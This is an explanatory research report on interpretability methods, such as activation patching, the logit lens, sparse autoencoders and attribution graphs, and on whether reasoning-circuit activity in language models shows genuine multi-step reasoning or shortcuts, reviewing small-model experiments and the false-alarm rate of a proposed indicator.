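# Reasoning-circuit engagement as an indicator of genuine multi-step reasoning in language models

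## What a reasoning circuit is and what it means for one to be engaged

A reasoning circuit is the set of parts inside a language model that would carry out the intermediate steps of a problem, and it is engaged when those parts help produce the model's answer. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. A model can reach the same correct answer by working through a problem or by taking a shortcut, and examining its internal computations might show which it did.

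The question "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" requires two facts, which researchers call hops. The first is that the Eiffel Tower stands in France, and the second is that the capital of France is Paris. France, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge entity, meaning the intermediate answer that links the hops. A model may identify France first and then its capital. It may also go straight from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", because the two occur together in so much text. This is a shortcut, a route to the answer that skips the intermediate steps, such as a memorised association or a guess based on frequency.

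Genuine multi-step reasoning here means computing intermediate results and using them to reach an answer, so that changing an intermediate result changes the answer accordingly. If an experimenter replaced France with Italy inside the model, a model that reasons would answer Rome, while one using the shortcut would still answer Paris. Not everyone accepts this definition, as discussed below. The reasoning in the example is latent, meaning that it happens inside the network without any steps being written out. A model can also write out its steps in a chain of thought before answering. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, calls these two forms implicit and explicit.

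### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and updates those lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small, has twelve layers with twelve heads each, for a total of 144 heads and twelve MLP blocks (*MechRL*, 2026).

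The running list of numbers at one token position is the residual stream. Heads and MLP blocks take their input from it and add their output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. The final state is therefore the original token plus the sum of everything that every component wrote along the way. This is what makes transformers open to dissection, since a researcher can remove or replace one term of the sum and let the rest of the computation run on. Any such internal value is an activation.

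Attention heads move information between positions. In the example, they can carry what the model has gathered at "Tower" to the end of the question, where the answer has to appear. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. MLP blocks work on one position at a time and do much of the factual recall. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

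A component in layer 20 can use only what the layers before it have written. A model that reasons its way to Paris in a single forward pass must therefore produce France in one layer and use it to produce Paris in a later one. If the model produces France too late, it has no layers left for the second hop.

### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it formally as a subgraph of the model's whole computation, where the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them. A reasoning circuit for the Eiffel Tower question would include the components that produce "France", the components that turn a country into its capital, and the path between them.

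Models can also have circuits for shortcuts such as memorization. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) applies the same search to models that recite their training text word for word, which involves little if any reasoning. Finding a circuit behind an answer is therefore not evidence of reasoning by itself, because one also has to know what the circuit computes.

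The claim that a circuit explains a behaviour can be tested. A circuit is faithful, in the usual definition that *Circuit Condensation* (2026) repeats, if the model still performs the behaviour when the experimenter replaces the activations outside the circuit. In practice, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

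Researchers usually look for a circuit by averaging over a set of prompts for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that this procedure returns a single circuit even when the model handles different prompts in different ways. This is especially a problem for landmark questions, because the model may well reason through some and take shortcuts on others, and the average would blend the two. Researchers can instead trace a circuit for each prompt separately, but this takes more work and leaves it unclear how far the result extends. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which even the averaged circuits changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased.

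### How researchers look inside

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another to see what it causes. In the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out, the experimenter would run the Eiffel Tower question and save the activations, then run the same question about the Colosseum while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries something that separates the two questions. A common measure takes M, the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome, and computes

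recovery = (M patched − M Colosseum) / (M Eiffel − M Colosseum).

Suppose M is −4 on the Colosseum question and +4 on the Eiffel Tower question, and the patch brings it to +2. The patch has then recovered 6/8, or 75%, of the difference. Copying an activation from a working run into a broken one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can disagree. Restoring one component has no effect if the answer also depends on a second one that is still broken. Breaking one component has no effect if another can produce the answer alone, so a model that runs the route through France and the shortcut in parallel may keep answering Paris after the experimenter has destroyed the route through France.

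Ablation is a blunter method, in which the experimenter switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and sees what fails. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, since zero is not a special value for the network. Both versions remove everything the component was doing, including work unrelated to landmarks. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because backup components sometimes take over. In one experiment Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

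The logit lens reads a model's intermediate state without changing it. It applies the model's final conversion step to an intermediate layer, as if the model had to answer at that point, and lists the top-ranked tokens. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for non-experts, the prompt asks for the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the state at "Tower" in layer 20 ranks France first and Paris third. The model doesn't need the country to answer, but France is readable there anyway, presumably because a model that recognises the Eiffel Tower calls up much of what it has learned about it. When the user copies that whole state into a prompt about the Colosseum, the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Because the state holds both the country and the city, the patch doesn't show which of them changed the answer.

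Patchscopes reads an internal state by inserting it into a second prompt and letting the model put it into words. The second prompt might consist of repetitions such as "cat → cat; hello → hello" with an open slot at the end, so that the model continues the pattern by naming whatever the inserted state represents. *Patchscopes* (2024) treats the logit lens as a special case of this procedure, which is more flexible because the second prompt can request a description or an attribute instead of a single word. However, the model may make further inferences while decoding. For example, it could receive a state that represents only the Eiffel Tower and supply France itself. Barez and colleagues report that related decoders trained for this task often behave similarly, inferring an explanation from a reconstructed input.

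Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the dictionary, z holds the weights, the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second keeps most weights at zero. The directions are features, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. A France feature that is active at "Tower" would be a candidate for the bridge entity. The label remains a human guess, and a feature that seems to stand for reasoning may respond only to words such as "therefore". Barez and colleagues also advise treating any set of features as one workable decomposition among several, because other dictionaries can reconstruct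 the same activations equally well.

A sparse autoencoder describes a state but not how an MLP block turned one state into the next. A transcoder describes that step. It is a sparse, more readable substitute for an MLP block that learns to predict the block's output from its input using features, so it can show a feature for the Eiffel Tower giving rise to one for France. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with transcoders. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts, so its computation could differ considerably from the original's.

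The same team uses transcoders to build attribution graphs. An attribution graph maps how strongly input tokens and features influence one another and the output for one prompt. The team adds back the transcoders' errors for that prompt and holds the attention patterns fixed, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Each edge is the source feature's activity times a connection weight. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

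This method is close to ideal for the Eiffel Tower question, because one could compare the path through France with the direct edge to Paris. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, however, so it doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Matching outputs also don't guarantee the same mechanism, since the match is exact by construction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore perturb features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. They mostly do, with some deviations. Barez and colleagues add that transcoders of this kind reproduce factual recall better than complex reasoning or arithmetic, which is a drawback for studying reasoning.

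### Active, used, correctly executed

"The circuit was engaged" can mean that it was active, that the answer causally depended on it, or that it carried out its steps correctly. Papers do not always specify which, and each meaning requires a different measurement.

A researcher can test whether a circuit is active just by reading the model's internal states. This means recording feature activations, or applying the logit lens or Patchscopes, and comparing the result with a baseline. The baseline should include prompts that do not need the computation. Without those prompts, a researcher would mistake the France that PatchLens finds at "Tower" for a step of reasoning.

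Showing that a model causally uses a circuit requires intervening on it. Barez and colleagues list three properties to test: necessity (Paris becomes less likely when the circuit is off), sufficiency (Paris survives when only the circuit runs) and specificity (unrelated answers don't change). If turning the circuit off has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because another route may have produced the answer instead. The most informative intervention replaces the intermediate result rather than deleting it, such as by swapping France for Italy. Anthropic researchers have made this kind of swap on a question about Dallas.

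Whether a circuit executes correctly depends on the content of its steps. A model could wrongly place the Eiffel Tower in Belgium, then correctly name Brussels as that country's capital. The circuit is active and the answer depends on it, but one of its steps is wrong. To detect the error, a researcher must read the intermediate result and compare it with the true one. This requires an answer key for the steps as well as the final answer, which is easy to write for landmarks but hard for open-ended problems. Techniques that predict wrong answers from internal activity, such as circuit-based reasoning verification, look for signs of faulty execution without such a key.

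### Correct answers and reasoned answers

Route and correctness vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | Eiffel Tower → France → Paris | Eiffel Tower → Belgium → Brussels |
| **Shortcut** | Eiffel Tower → Paris | Statue of Liberty → New York |

The last cell needs a different landmark. Going straight from a monument to its city gives the right answer for the Eiffel Tower only because the tower is in a capital. For the Statue of Liberty, the same step gives New York, but the right answer is Washington.

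Benchmarks come with answer keys for checking whether a model's answer is correct, but nothing comparable exists for checking how the model reached it. To learn which route a pretrained model took to a particular answer, researchers have to intervene on its internals, so their evidence comes from the same kind of measurement they are trying to validate. They can avoid this problem by training a small model on a task whose algorithm is known, or by writing questions that offer no shortcut. Most studies have neither, so they only check engagement against correctness. A positive result is then ambiguous, because questions about famous landmarks, for example, may produce both stronger internal activity and more correct answers, whichever route the model takes.

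In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 correct answers, 700 by reasoning and 300 by shortcuts. The reasoning circuit is active in 90% of the reasoned answers and 40% of the shortcut answers.

| | Circuit active | Circuit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Shortcut | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| All correct answers | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

When the circuit is active, the model is then reasoning in 630 of 750 cases, or 84%. That is better than the 70% expected without looking at the circuit, but a smaller improvement than one might expect from the 90% figure. When the circuit is inactive, the model is still reasoning in 70 of 250 cases, or 28%. As a detector of reasoning, the circuit has an AUROC of 75%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector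 gives 100%.

The 84% also depends on the share of answers that came from reasoning. If only 300 of the 1,000 answers did, the same circuit would be active in 270 reasoned answers and 280 shortcut answers, so only 49% of the answers with an active circuit would have come from reasoning. A detector calibrated on hard questions could therefore mislead on easy ones.

Researchers with only an answer key can measure only the bottom row, which shows that the circuit is active in 750 of 1,000 correct answers. They would get the same total if the circuit were active in 75% of reasoned answers and 75% of shortcut answers, and then its activity wouldn't help them tell which route the model took. In either case, if the circuit were less active in wrong answers, they could truthfully report that engagement predicts correctness.

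### What counts as genuine reasoning

All of this presumes that the rows of the table mark a real difference, and researchers dispute how to draw it.

Many people judge reasoning by behaviour and say that a system reasons if it copes with new cases. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) contrasts flexible adaptation with retrieving training responses by surface features, and treats the frequent failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A" as a warning sign. In the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the New York University researcher Tal Linzen wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it. To test behaviour, a researcher could invent a tower, tell the model it is in Peru, and see whether the model answers Lima when asked for the capital of the tower's country. Such tests need no access to the model's internals, but they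 describe a tendency across many questions, and a model that passes may still have taken the shortcut on the Eiffel Tower.

Under the mechanistic standard, an individual answer counts as genuine reasoning only if the model reached it through the right intermediate computation. Pan and colleagues use this standard when they write that models often bypass genuine multi-step reasoning through direct associations between the subject and the final answer. This report also uses a mechanistic definition, which allows individual steps to rely on memory. "The capital of France is Paris" is a memorised fact, but the model reasons when it uses the result of one recall as the input to the next.

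In the Quanta essay, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the practical reason to care how a model reaches its answers. She wants "the right answer for the right reason" because that makes a system trustworthy on problems whose answers people can't check. She grants that how much this matters depends on the use. Biologists rely on AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure program, though it works by statistical associations that nobody has spelled out. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further in the same essay and thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. His view is reasonable for mathematics with checkable proofs, but less convincing where people have only the model's answer to go on.

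Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. They separate it from memorisation, which reproduces text almost exactly, and from what they call comprehension, which works by learned association. The jump from Eiffel Tower to Paris would be comprehension. The route through France is only slightly closer to reasoning, because it is a fixed sequence of two lookups. They accept that a transformer can run a fixed sequence in one pass, but argue that it cannot run an open-ended search. By this definition, much of the evidence on two-hop questions concerns a precursor of reasoning.

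The guide also favors evaluating written steps over internal states. It accepts that reasoning can happen internally, but outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most frontier models. This is a fair objection to using circuit methods as a general audit tool, though it leaves open whether they work where access exists. Mitchell points out, and the guide acknowledges, that written steps may not reflect what the model computed. To check, the guide suggests changing a written step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. This test applies the earlier swap of France for Italy to text.

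In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) place pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning at the ends of a spectrum rather than in separate categories. They trained a small model to solve equations while writing out the current equation at intervals. When the model wrote out the equation more often, it was more accurate and its correct answers more often came with correct steps, but it was also easier to disrupt by inserting an operation. When it never wrote out the equation, writing steps made it no more accurate than answering directly.

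Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, question whether human reasoning is as distinct from pattern matching as the contrast with models assumes. They gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 language models. The people averaged 71% correct, and both groups made errors because of details that should not matter, such as whether the thing to the north was Chicago or a painting. Content-sensitive neurons in the models contributed most to the similarity between the models' answers and people's. However, this finding concerns only that similarity, and the stronger models, which scored up to 90%, answered less like people.

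Two papers present views at opposite ends of the debate over whether language models reason. Højer's *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) sets out the view that models match statistical patterns and do not genuinely reason, while *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) proposes that simulated reasoning can be a form of genuine reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta that reasoning models sit "somewhere in the middle", closer to pattern matching.

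If the difference is one of degree, we can't expect any circuit to support a yes-or-no verdict on each answer, because both routes can add to the score for Paris within a single pass. The quantity to estimate is then the share of the score that comes through France. An experimenter can estimate it by removing France and measuring how far the score for Paris falls, and by replacing France with Italy and measuring how far the output shifts towards Rome.

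## Reasoning circuits in small models trained on known tasks

Researchers have found the clearest reasoning circuits in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. They invent the facts in these tasks, so they know which combinations they left out of the training data. With a pretrained model, nobody can be certain which facts appeared together in the training text, so a correct answer may have been memorized. Researchers also know which steps would solve an artificial task, so they can check the model's intermediate results, and they can retrain the model with one thing changed.

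### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the edges of a random 16-node binary tree, then names a leaf as the goal, followed by the root. The model must output the path from root to goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the full correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

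Forks in the path are the hard part, because the model has to choose a child before it has written anything about the nodes below. The easiest solution is to start at the goal and work upwards, since every node has only one parent. This is called backward chaining, and the model does it in a single forward pass.

Suppose the tree contains the edges A→B, B→C and C→G, and the goal is G. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of G now also holds C. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge ending in G and copies its start, C. Layer 3 finds B in the same way, and layer 4 finds A. Each layer after the first climbs one edge, so six layers can climb five edges.

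Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that place should work equally well. They made such swaps and computed

recovery = (L scrubbed − L random) / (L model − L random),

where L is the prediction error and "random" means guessing uniformly. Recovery was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than ablation gives, because it tests what a head contributes as well as whether the answer depends on it.

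On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers no longer fit this description. The model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the partial paths at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Later layers join partial paths that overlap. When the researchers replaced the registers' contents with contents from other trees, predictions did not change for paths of up to four edges, changed minimally at five and changed substantially on longer paths, so the registers matter when the path is too long for the single climb.

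The last two layers also perform a one-step lookahead, which raises the scores of the current node's children unless they are dead ends. This heuristic often works on long paths because they have fewer side branches. The model therefore works out short paths but relies partly on the heuristic for long ones, a difference that can't be detected from its 99.7% accuracy. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although preliminary checks of other orders suggested similar mechanisms.

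### From memorised answers to combined facts

The tree prompts contain every fact the model needs, whereas a landmark question requires the model to recall the facts from its weights. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of this second problem with 2,000 invented entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, for 40,000 atomic facts. Two atomic facts that share an entity yield an inferred fact. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" yield the birth year of Barack's wife. They trained an eight-layer model on all the atomic facts and a portion of the inferred ones. They kept 5% of the atomic facts out of every inferred fact used in training, so those appeared only on their own.

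After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but had got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations right. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on combinations of the set-aside facts was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between two circuits. The memorising circuit goes straight from an entity and two relations to the answer. The generalising circuit finds the bridge entity in the lower five layers and uses it in the upper three to look up the other fact. To track the change, they patched the state that holds the bridge entity and counted how often the answer changed. The effect was very weak when grokking began and grew considerably afterwards.

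The generalising circuit prevails over the memorising circuit because it has fewer facts to store. The memorising circuit must store every atomic and inferred fact in the training data, while the generalising circuit stores each atomic fact at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones. With 7.2 inferred facts per atomic fact, the memorising circuit stores about 314,000 facts and the generalising circuit at most 80,000. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the circuit that stores less. Raising the ratio of inferred to atomic facts to 18 brought accuracy on unseen combinations to 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no such difference.

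This also explains why the model fails on the set-aside facts. It needs them in its upper layers for the second hop, but training did not store them there. The model does succeed on set-aside facts in comparison questions, such as which of two people is older. It retrieves both ages in parallel in its lower layers and compares them higher up, so one copy of each fact is enough. A model can therefore have a working circuit for a type of question and still be unable to use it for some of the facts it has stored.

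### A readable bridge entity is weak evidence

Wang and colleagues could read the bridge entity with the logit lens throughout grokking, including the period when the model was mostly memorising. In a similar setup, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, could decode the bridge entity 92.1% of the time during memorisation, although the model could answer hardly any new combinations. This is because a two-hop question is identical, up to the first relation, to a single-fact question whose answer is the bridge entity. A model that knows the fact will therefore represent the entity at that point, whether or not it later uses the entity.

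Ye and colleagues then moved the bridge state into a different question. In the earlier example, this would mean inserting "France" from the Eiffel Tower question into a question about the language of the Colosseum's country and checking whether the answer became French. The swap almost never worked during memorisation but began to work once the model could generalise. Its success therefore tracked reasoning, unlike the readout, which only showed that the entity was present.

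He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found the opposite mismatch in models whose layers share weights. They added training questions that used the set-aside facts only in the second hop. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose late in training, as in grokking, but the models did not reach the correct answers through a readable bridge entity. A failed readout doesn't prove that the entity was absent, but these models also failed to combine newly taught facts with old ones. Models with a readable bridge entity partly succeeded at this, but only when the new fact came in the first hop.

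He and colleagues also question how much grokking matters. When they supplied enough two-hop examples of every fact, the model formed the same internal route within 300,000 steps, while the model that grokked naturally needed about a million. They conclude that the route forms early and that the long training mainly connects more facts to it.

### From guessing to following a chain

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a three-layer model that switches from a heuristic to step-by-step lookup. Each prompt mixes together five unrelated chains of the form A→B, B→C, and ends with the starting name of one chain. The model has to give the final name in that chain.

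After about 400 training steps, the model was choosing roughly at random among the five names that end a chain. It isolated these names by adding the names that end a premise and subtracting those that start one. A bridge name ends one premise and starts another, so it cancels out, and only the final names remain. This method gives the right answer about one time in five without following any chain.

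After about 800 training steps, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model had switched to what Guo and colleagues call a sequential query. Layer 1 tags each name with the name before it, layer 2 uses the starting name to find the bridge, and layer 3 uses the bridge to find the last name. To test whether this mechanism caused the jump, they simulated it alone with three adjustable numbers. The simulation reproduced the jump but not the guessing phase. This fits their account, but it is a less direct test than intervening on the trained network, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with theirs.

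They then tested a pretrained model, Llama 2 7B. Adding one irrelevant chain to the prompt halved the probability it assigned to the right answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, the model handled prompts with four. A sequential query would generalise in this way, but the result is behavioural, and another mechanism could produce it.

### Longer chains need far more data

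In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the problem to three and four hops. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small on invented people and relations, with questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?"

In the four-hop model, researchers replaced the state at the last position, one layer at a time, with the state from a question that differed in a single intermediate person. Changing the first person mattered most in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people in deeper layers. The model looked up one person after another, and its answer depended on each.

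Learning to do this took 20,000 training questions for two hops, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. Yao and colleagues attributed the growth to the number of possible relation sequences. With 20 relations, there are 400 sequences of two but 160,000 sequences of four. When they fixed the first two relations in every four-hop question, 20,000 questions were enough again. Teaching shorter chains first also helped, and the model then needed only 100,000 four-hop questions in addition to the shorter ones. Since few texts spell out four-hop facts in such numbers, a pretrained model that answers a long-chain question without writing out the steps may well be using a different method.

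### Two explanations of failed composition

Researchers have proposed two explanations for the failure on set-aside facts, with different implications for what a correct answer shows. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, attribute the failure to the training data. If a model learns a→b and b→c separately, nothing requires it to represent b the same way in an answer as in a question. When they inserted the model's internal state for b as an answer where b would appear in a question, the model could not continue to c.

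Their remedy is to add trivial examples of the form b→b, which they call an identity bridge. In the simplest setting, with one relation per hop, this raised accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly 100%, although training contained no two-hop examples.

To find out why, they analysed a one-layer model that simply adds up a contribution from each input token. Its score for the answer c is

score(c) = W[a, c] + W[r₁, c] + W[r₂, c],

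where r₁ and r₂ are the relations and W is a learned table of scores. The relations are the same in every question, so only the entry for a can pick out the right c. The b→b examples, together with b→c, give b a high score for both b and c. Training favours tables whose rows share structure, so the row for a, which already points to b, takes on the preference for c as well. The model has learned to go directly from a to c and never computes b.

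The model used a shortcut even when it correctly answered questions it had never seen, so success on unseen combinations doesn't prove reasoning. Accuracy fell as Lin and colleagues added first-hop relations, up to nine, presumably because a direct link from "a" cannot distinguish between many answers. GPT-2's accuracy fell along with the one-layer model's, and its score patterns were similar, which suggests that it uses the same shortcut but doesn't establish it. With stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights, accuracy improved and the internal state for "a, r₁" moved closer to the state for "b", which looks more like a genuine first hop.

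Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, attribute failures on two-hop questions to how the model's layers divide the work. On single-fact questions, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up a fact about a subject that reaches them as an intermediate result. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear function could predict the model's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly on single-fact questions, but much less well on two-hop questions.

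They also tried two fixes. Training the upper layers on the set-aside facts, presented as internal states instead of words, substantially improved composition. So did using a looped model, which passes its output through the same layers again. This lets the layers that answer single-fact questions also perform the second hop. When only the second fact was set aside, accuracy rose from near chance to 97%. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped model reached 79%.

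The two accounts can both be right, because the models were trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues used 273,600 two-hop examples, and each of their entities has around 400 two-hop answers. A direct link from entity to answer would be little use there, so their looped model is more likely to be performing both lookups. The bridge entity's state in the middle of that model also closely resembled the same entity's state as an input. Reusing the layers would require this resemblance, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the answer depends on the bridge entity's state.

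### How depth limits latent reasoning

The number of layers limits how many hops a model can make in a single forward pass. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) treats each attention layer as one round of communication between positions, so that a question with k hops usually needs at least k layers. The sequential query of Guo and colleagues needs k + 1 layers because it uses one layer to attach names to each other.

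Yao and colleagues prove a bound for facts held in the weights:

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of numerical precision, d the width of the model and H the number of heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention does not depend on the starting entity, and it holds for the hardest sets of relations. It shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to k if the rest of the model stays fixed. For a model the size of GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision, however, the bound does not demand even a second layer until the chain exceeds a million hops. The practical evidence for a limit is the layer-by-layer lookup that Yao and colleagues observed.

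When the facts are in the prompt, a model can exceed this limit by working on several parts of the chain in parallel. It can join B→C to C→D before it has worked out that A leads to B, as the tree model does with its register tokens. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the maximum for L layers of sufficient width between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps. For six layers, that is between 31 and 121 steps, compared with five for a single climb up the tree. Counting layers is therefore not enough to rule out multi-step reasoning, and a search for one hop per layer could miss a circuit that merges partial chains.

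A model that writes out its steps is much less constrained by its number of layers, because each new token starts another pass through all of them. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that can find paths in trees this way.

### What remains open for large models

These experiments show that transformers can reason latently and that interventions can detect it when researchers know what to look for, but not how often large pretrained models reason this way. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether models trained on natural language use similar mechanisms, and Yao and colleagues tested no model with more than 770 million parameters.

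Training data is one reason to doubt that results from small models carry over to large ones. Pan and colleagues cite work finding that natural text often contains too few inferred facts per atomic fact to trigger grokking, and other work finding that grokking during large-scale pretraining happens at different times in different domains. A large model could therefore have a generalising circuit for geography but only memorised answers for film. Real facts also vary in frequency, unlike invented ones, which makes shortcuts more effective.

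The order of steps may also differ, since in some pretrained models the answer becomes readable before the bridge entity does. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned pretrained models had a stronger direct association between subject and answer on the two-hop questions they answered correctly. They may have used this association as a shortcut, but a model could have it and still reason.

Most of these studies also report averages over many questions, but an indicator has to classify individual answers. Studies of models trained to memorise noisy labels, or to solve arithmetic problems with shuffled premises, come closer to testing whether an indicator can do this.

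## Testing the indicator on models trained to reason or to memorise

Researchers can use training to limit how a model can reach an answer. They can withhold the information a computation needs, so that the model can't learn that computation, or train the model on arbitrary wrong answers, which it has to memorise. If an indicator signals reasoning in either case, the result is a false positive.

### Two models that write database queries

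In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two copies of the same 33-million-parameter model to turn English requests into SQL database queries. One copy was trained with the schema (the table's name and columns) alongside every request, and the other was trained without it. In one example, the request is "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", and the schema lists a table called "backup" with a column called "website". The right query is SELECT website FROM backup, so the model should match the words of the request to the names in the schema. The intended computation is clear and only one model had the chance to learn it, though it is a lookup rather than multi-step reasoning.

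On new requests, the model trained without the schema still got 93.5% of table and column names right, compared with 99.1% for the other model. This is less surprising given the training data, which come from a collection described in *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025). The collection draws on 200 table names and 300 column names, and its requests use synonyms for only 80% of the table names and 50% of the column names. A model can therefore copy many names straight from the request and learn from thousands of examples that "url" usually means "website".

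### The three rules

To look for a schema-checking circuit, Habibi and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts. The clean prompt in each pair has the correct column name in its schema, and the corrupted prompt has a different word in that position. They measured D, the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the incorrect one, and computed

Δ = D(clean) − D(corrupted).

An example passes the sensitivity rule if |Δ| is at least 0.4, which means that the schema word affects the model's preference.

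For the recovery rule, the experimenters patch the clean run's residual stream into the corrupted run at the position of the schema word, one layer L at a time, and compute

recovery(L) = sign(Δ) × (D(patched at L) − D(corrupted)) / |Δ|,

counting negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The example passes if the best layer recovers at least 90% of the gap.

The last rule tests whether the same layer works across examples. The experimenters find the layer L* that most often reaches 90% recovery, and an example passes if L* reaches 90% recovery on that example.

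Suppose D is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, so Δ is 2. If patching layer 1 raises D to 2.9, it recovers 1.9/2, or 95%. The example passes all three rules if layer 1 is also L*, or if patching L* recovers as much.

The model trained with the schema passed all three rules on 76% of the pairs, and the model trained without it passed on 59%. Each type had 20 pairs.

| Type of word pair | Example | Trained with schema | Trained without schema |
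|---|---|---|---|
| Related, both column names | price / cost | 55% | 25% |
| Related, neither a column name | mouse / rat | 80% | 45% |
| Unrelated, both column names | price / brand | 75% | 70% |
| Unrelated, neither a column name | mouse / car | 95% | 85% |
| Unrelated, one a column name | price / rat | 75% | 70% |
| All pairs | | 76% | 59% |

The paper reports the average difference in Δ between the models as 1.23 in its text and 0.93 in its table, so the pass rates are the safer result to use.

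### A false-alarm rate of 59%

Habibi and colleagues take the 17-point gap as evidence that their rules separate learning an algorithm from matching patterns. The gap does suggest that the rules detect some difference between the models, and it stayed between 10 and 20 points when they changed the thresholds. But the rules do badly as a test of individual answers. The model trained without the schema could not have learned to consult one, so its 59% is a false-alarm rate. In a set of answers drawn equally from the two models, only 56% of the passes would come from the model trained with the schema, compared with 50% from guessing. The corresponding AUROC is 58.5%.

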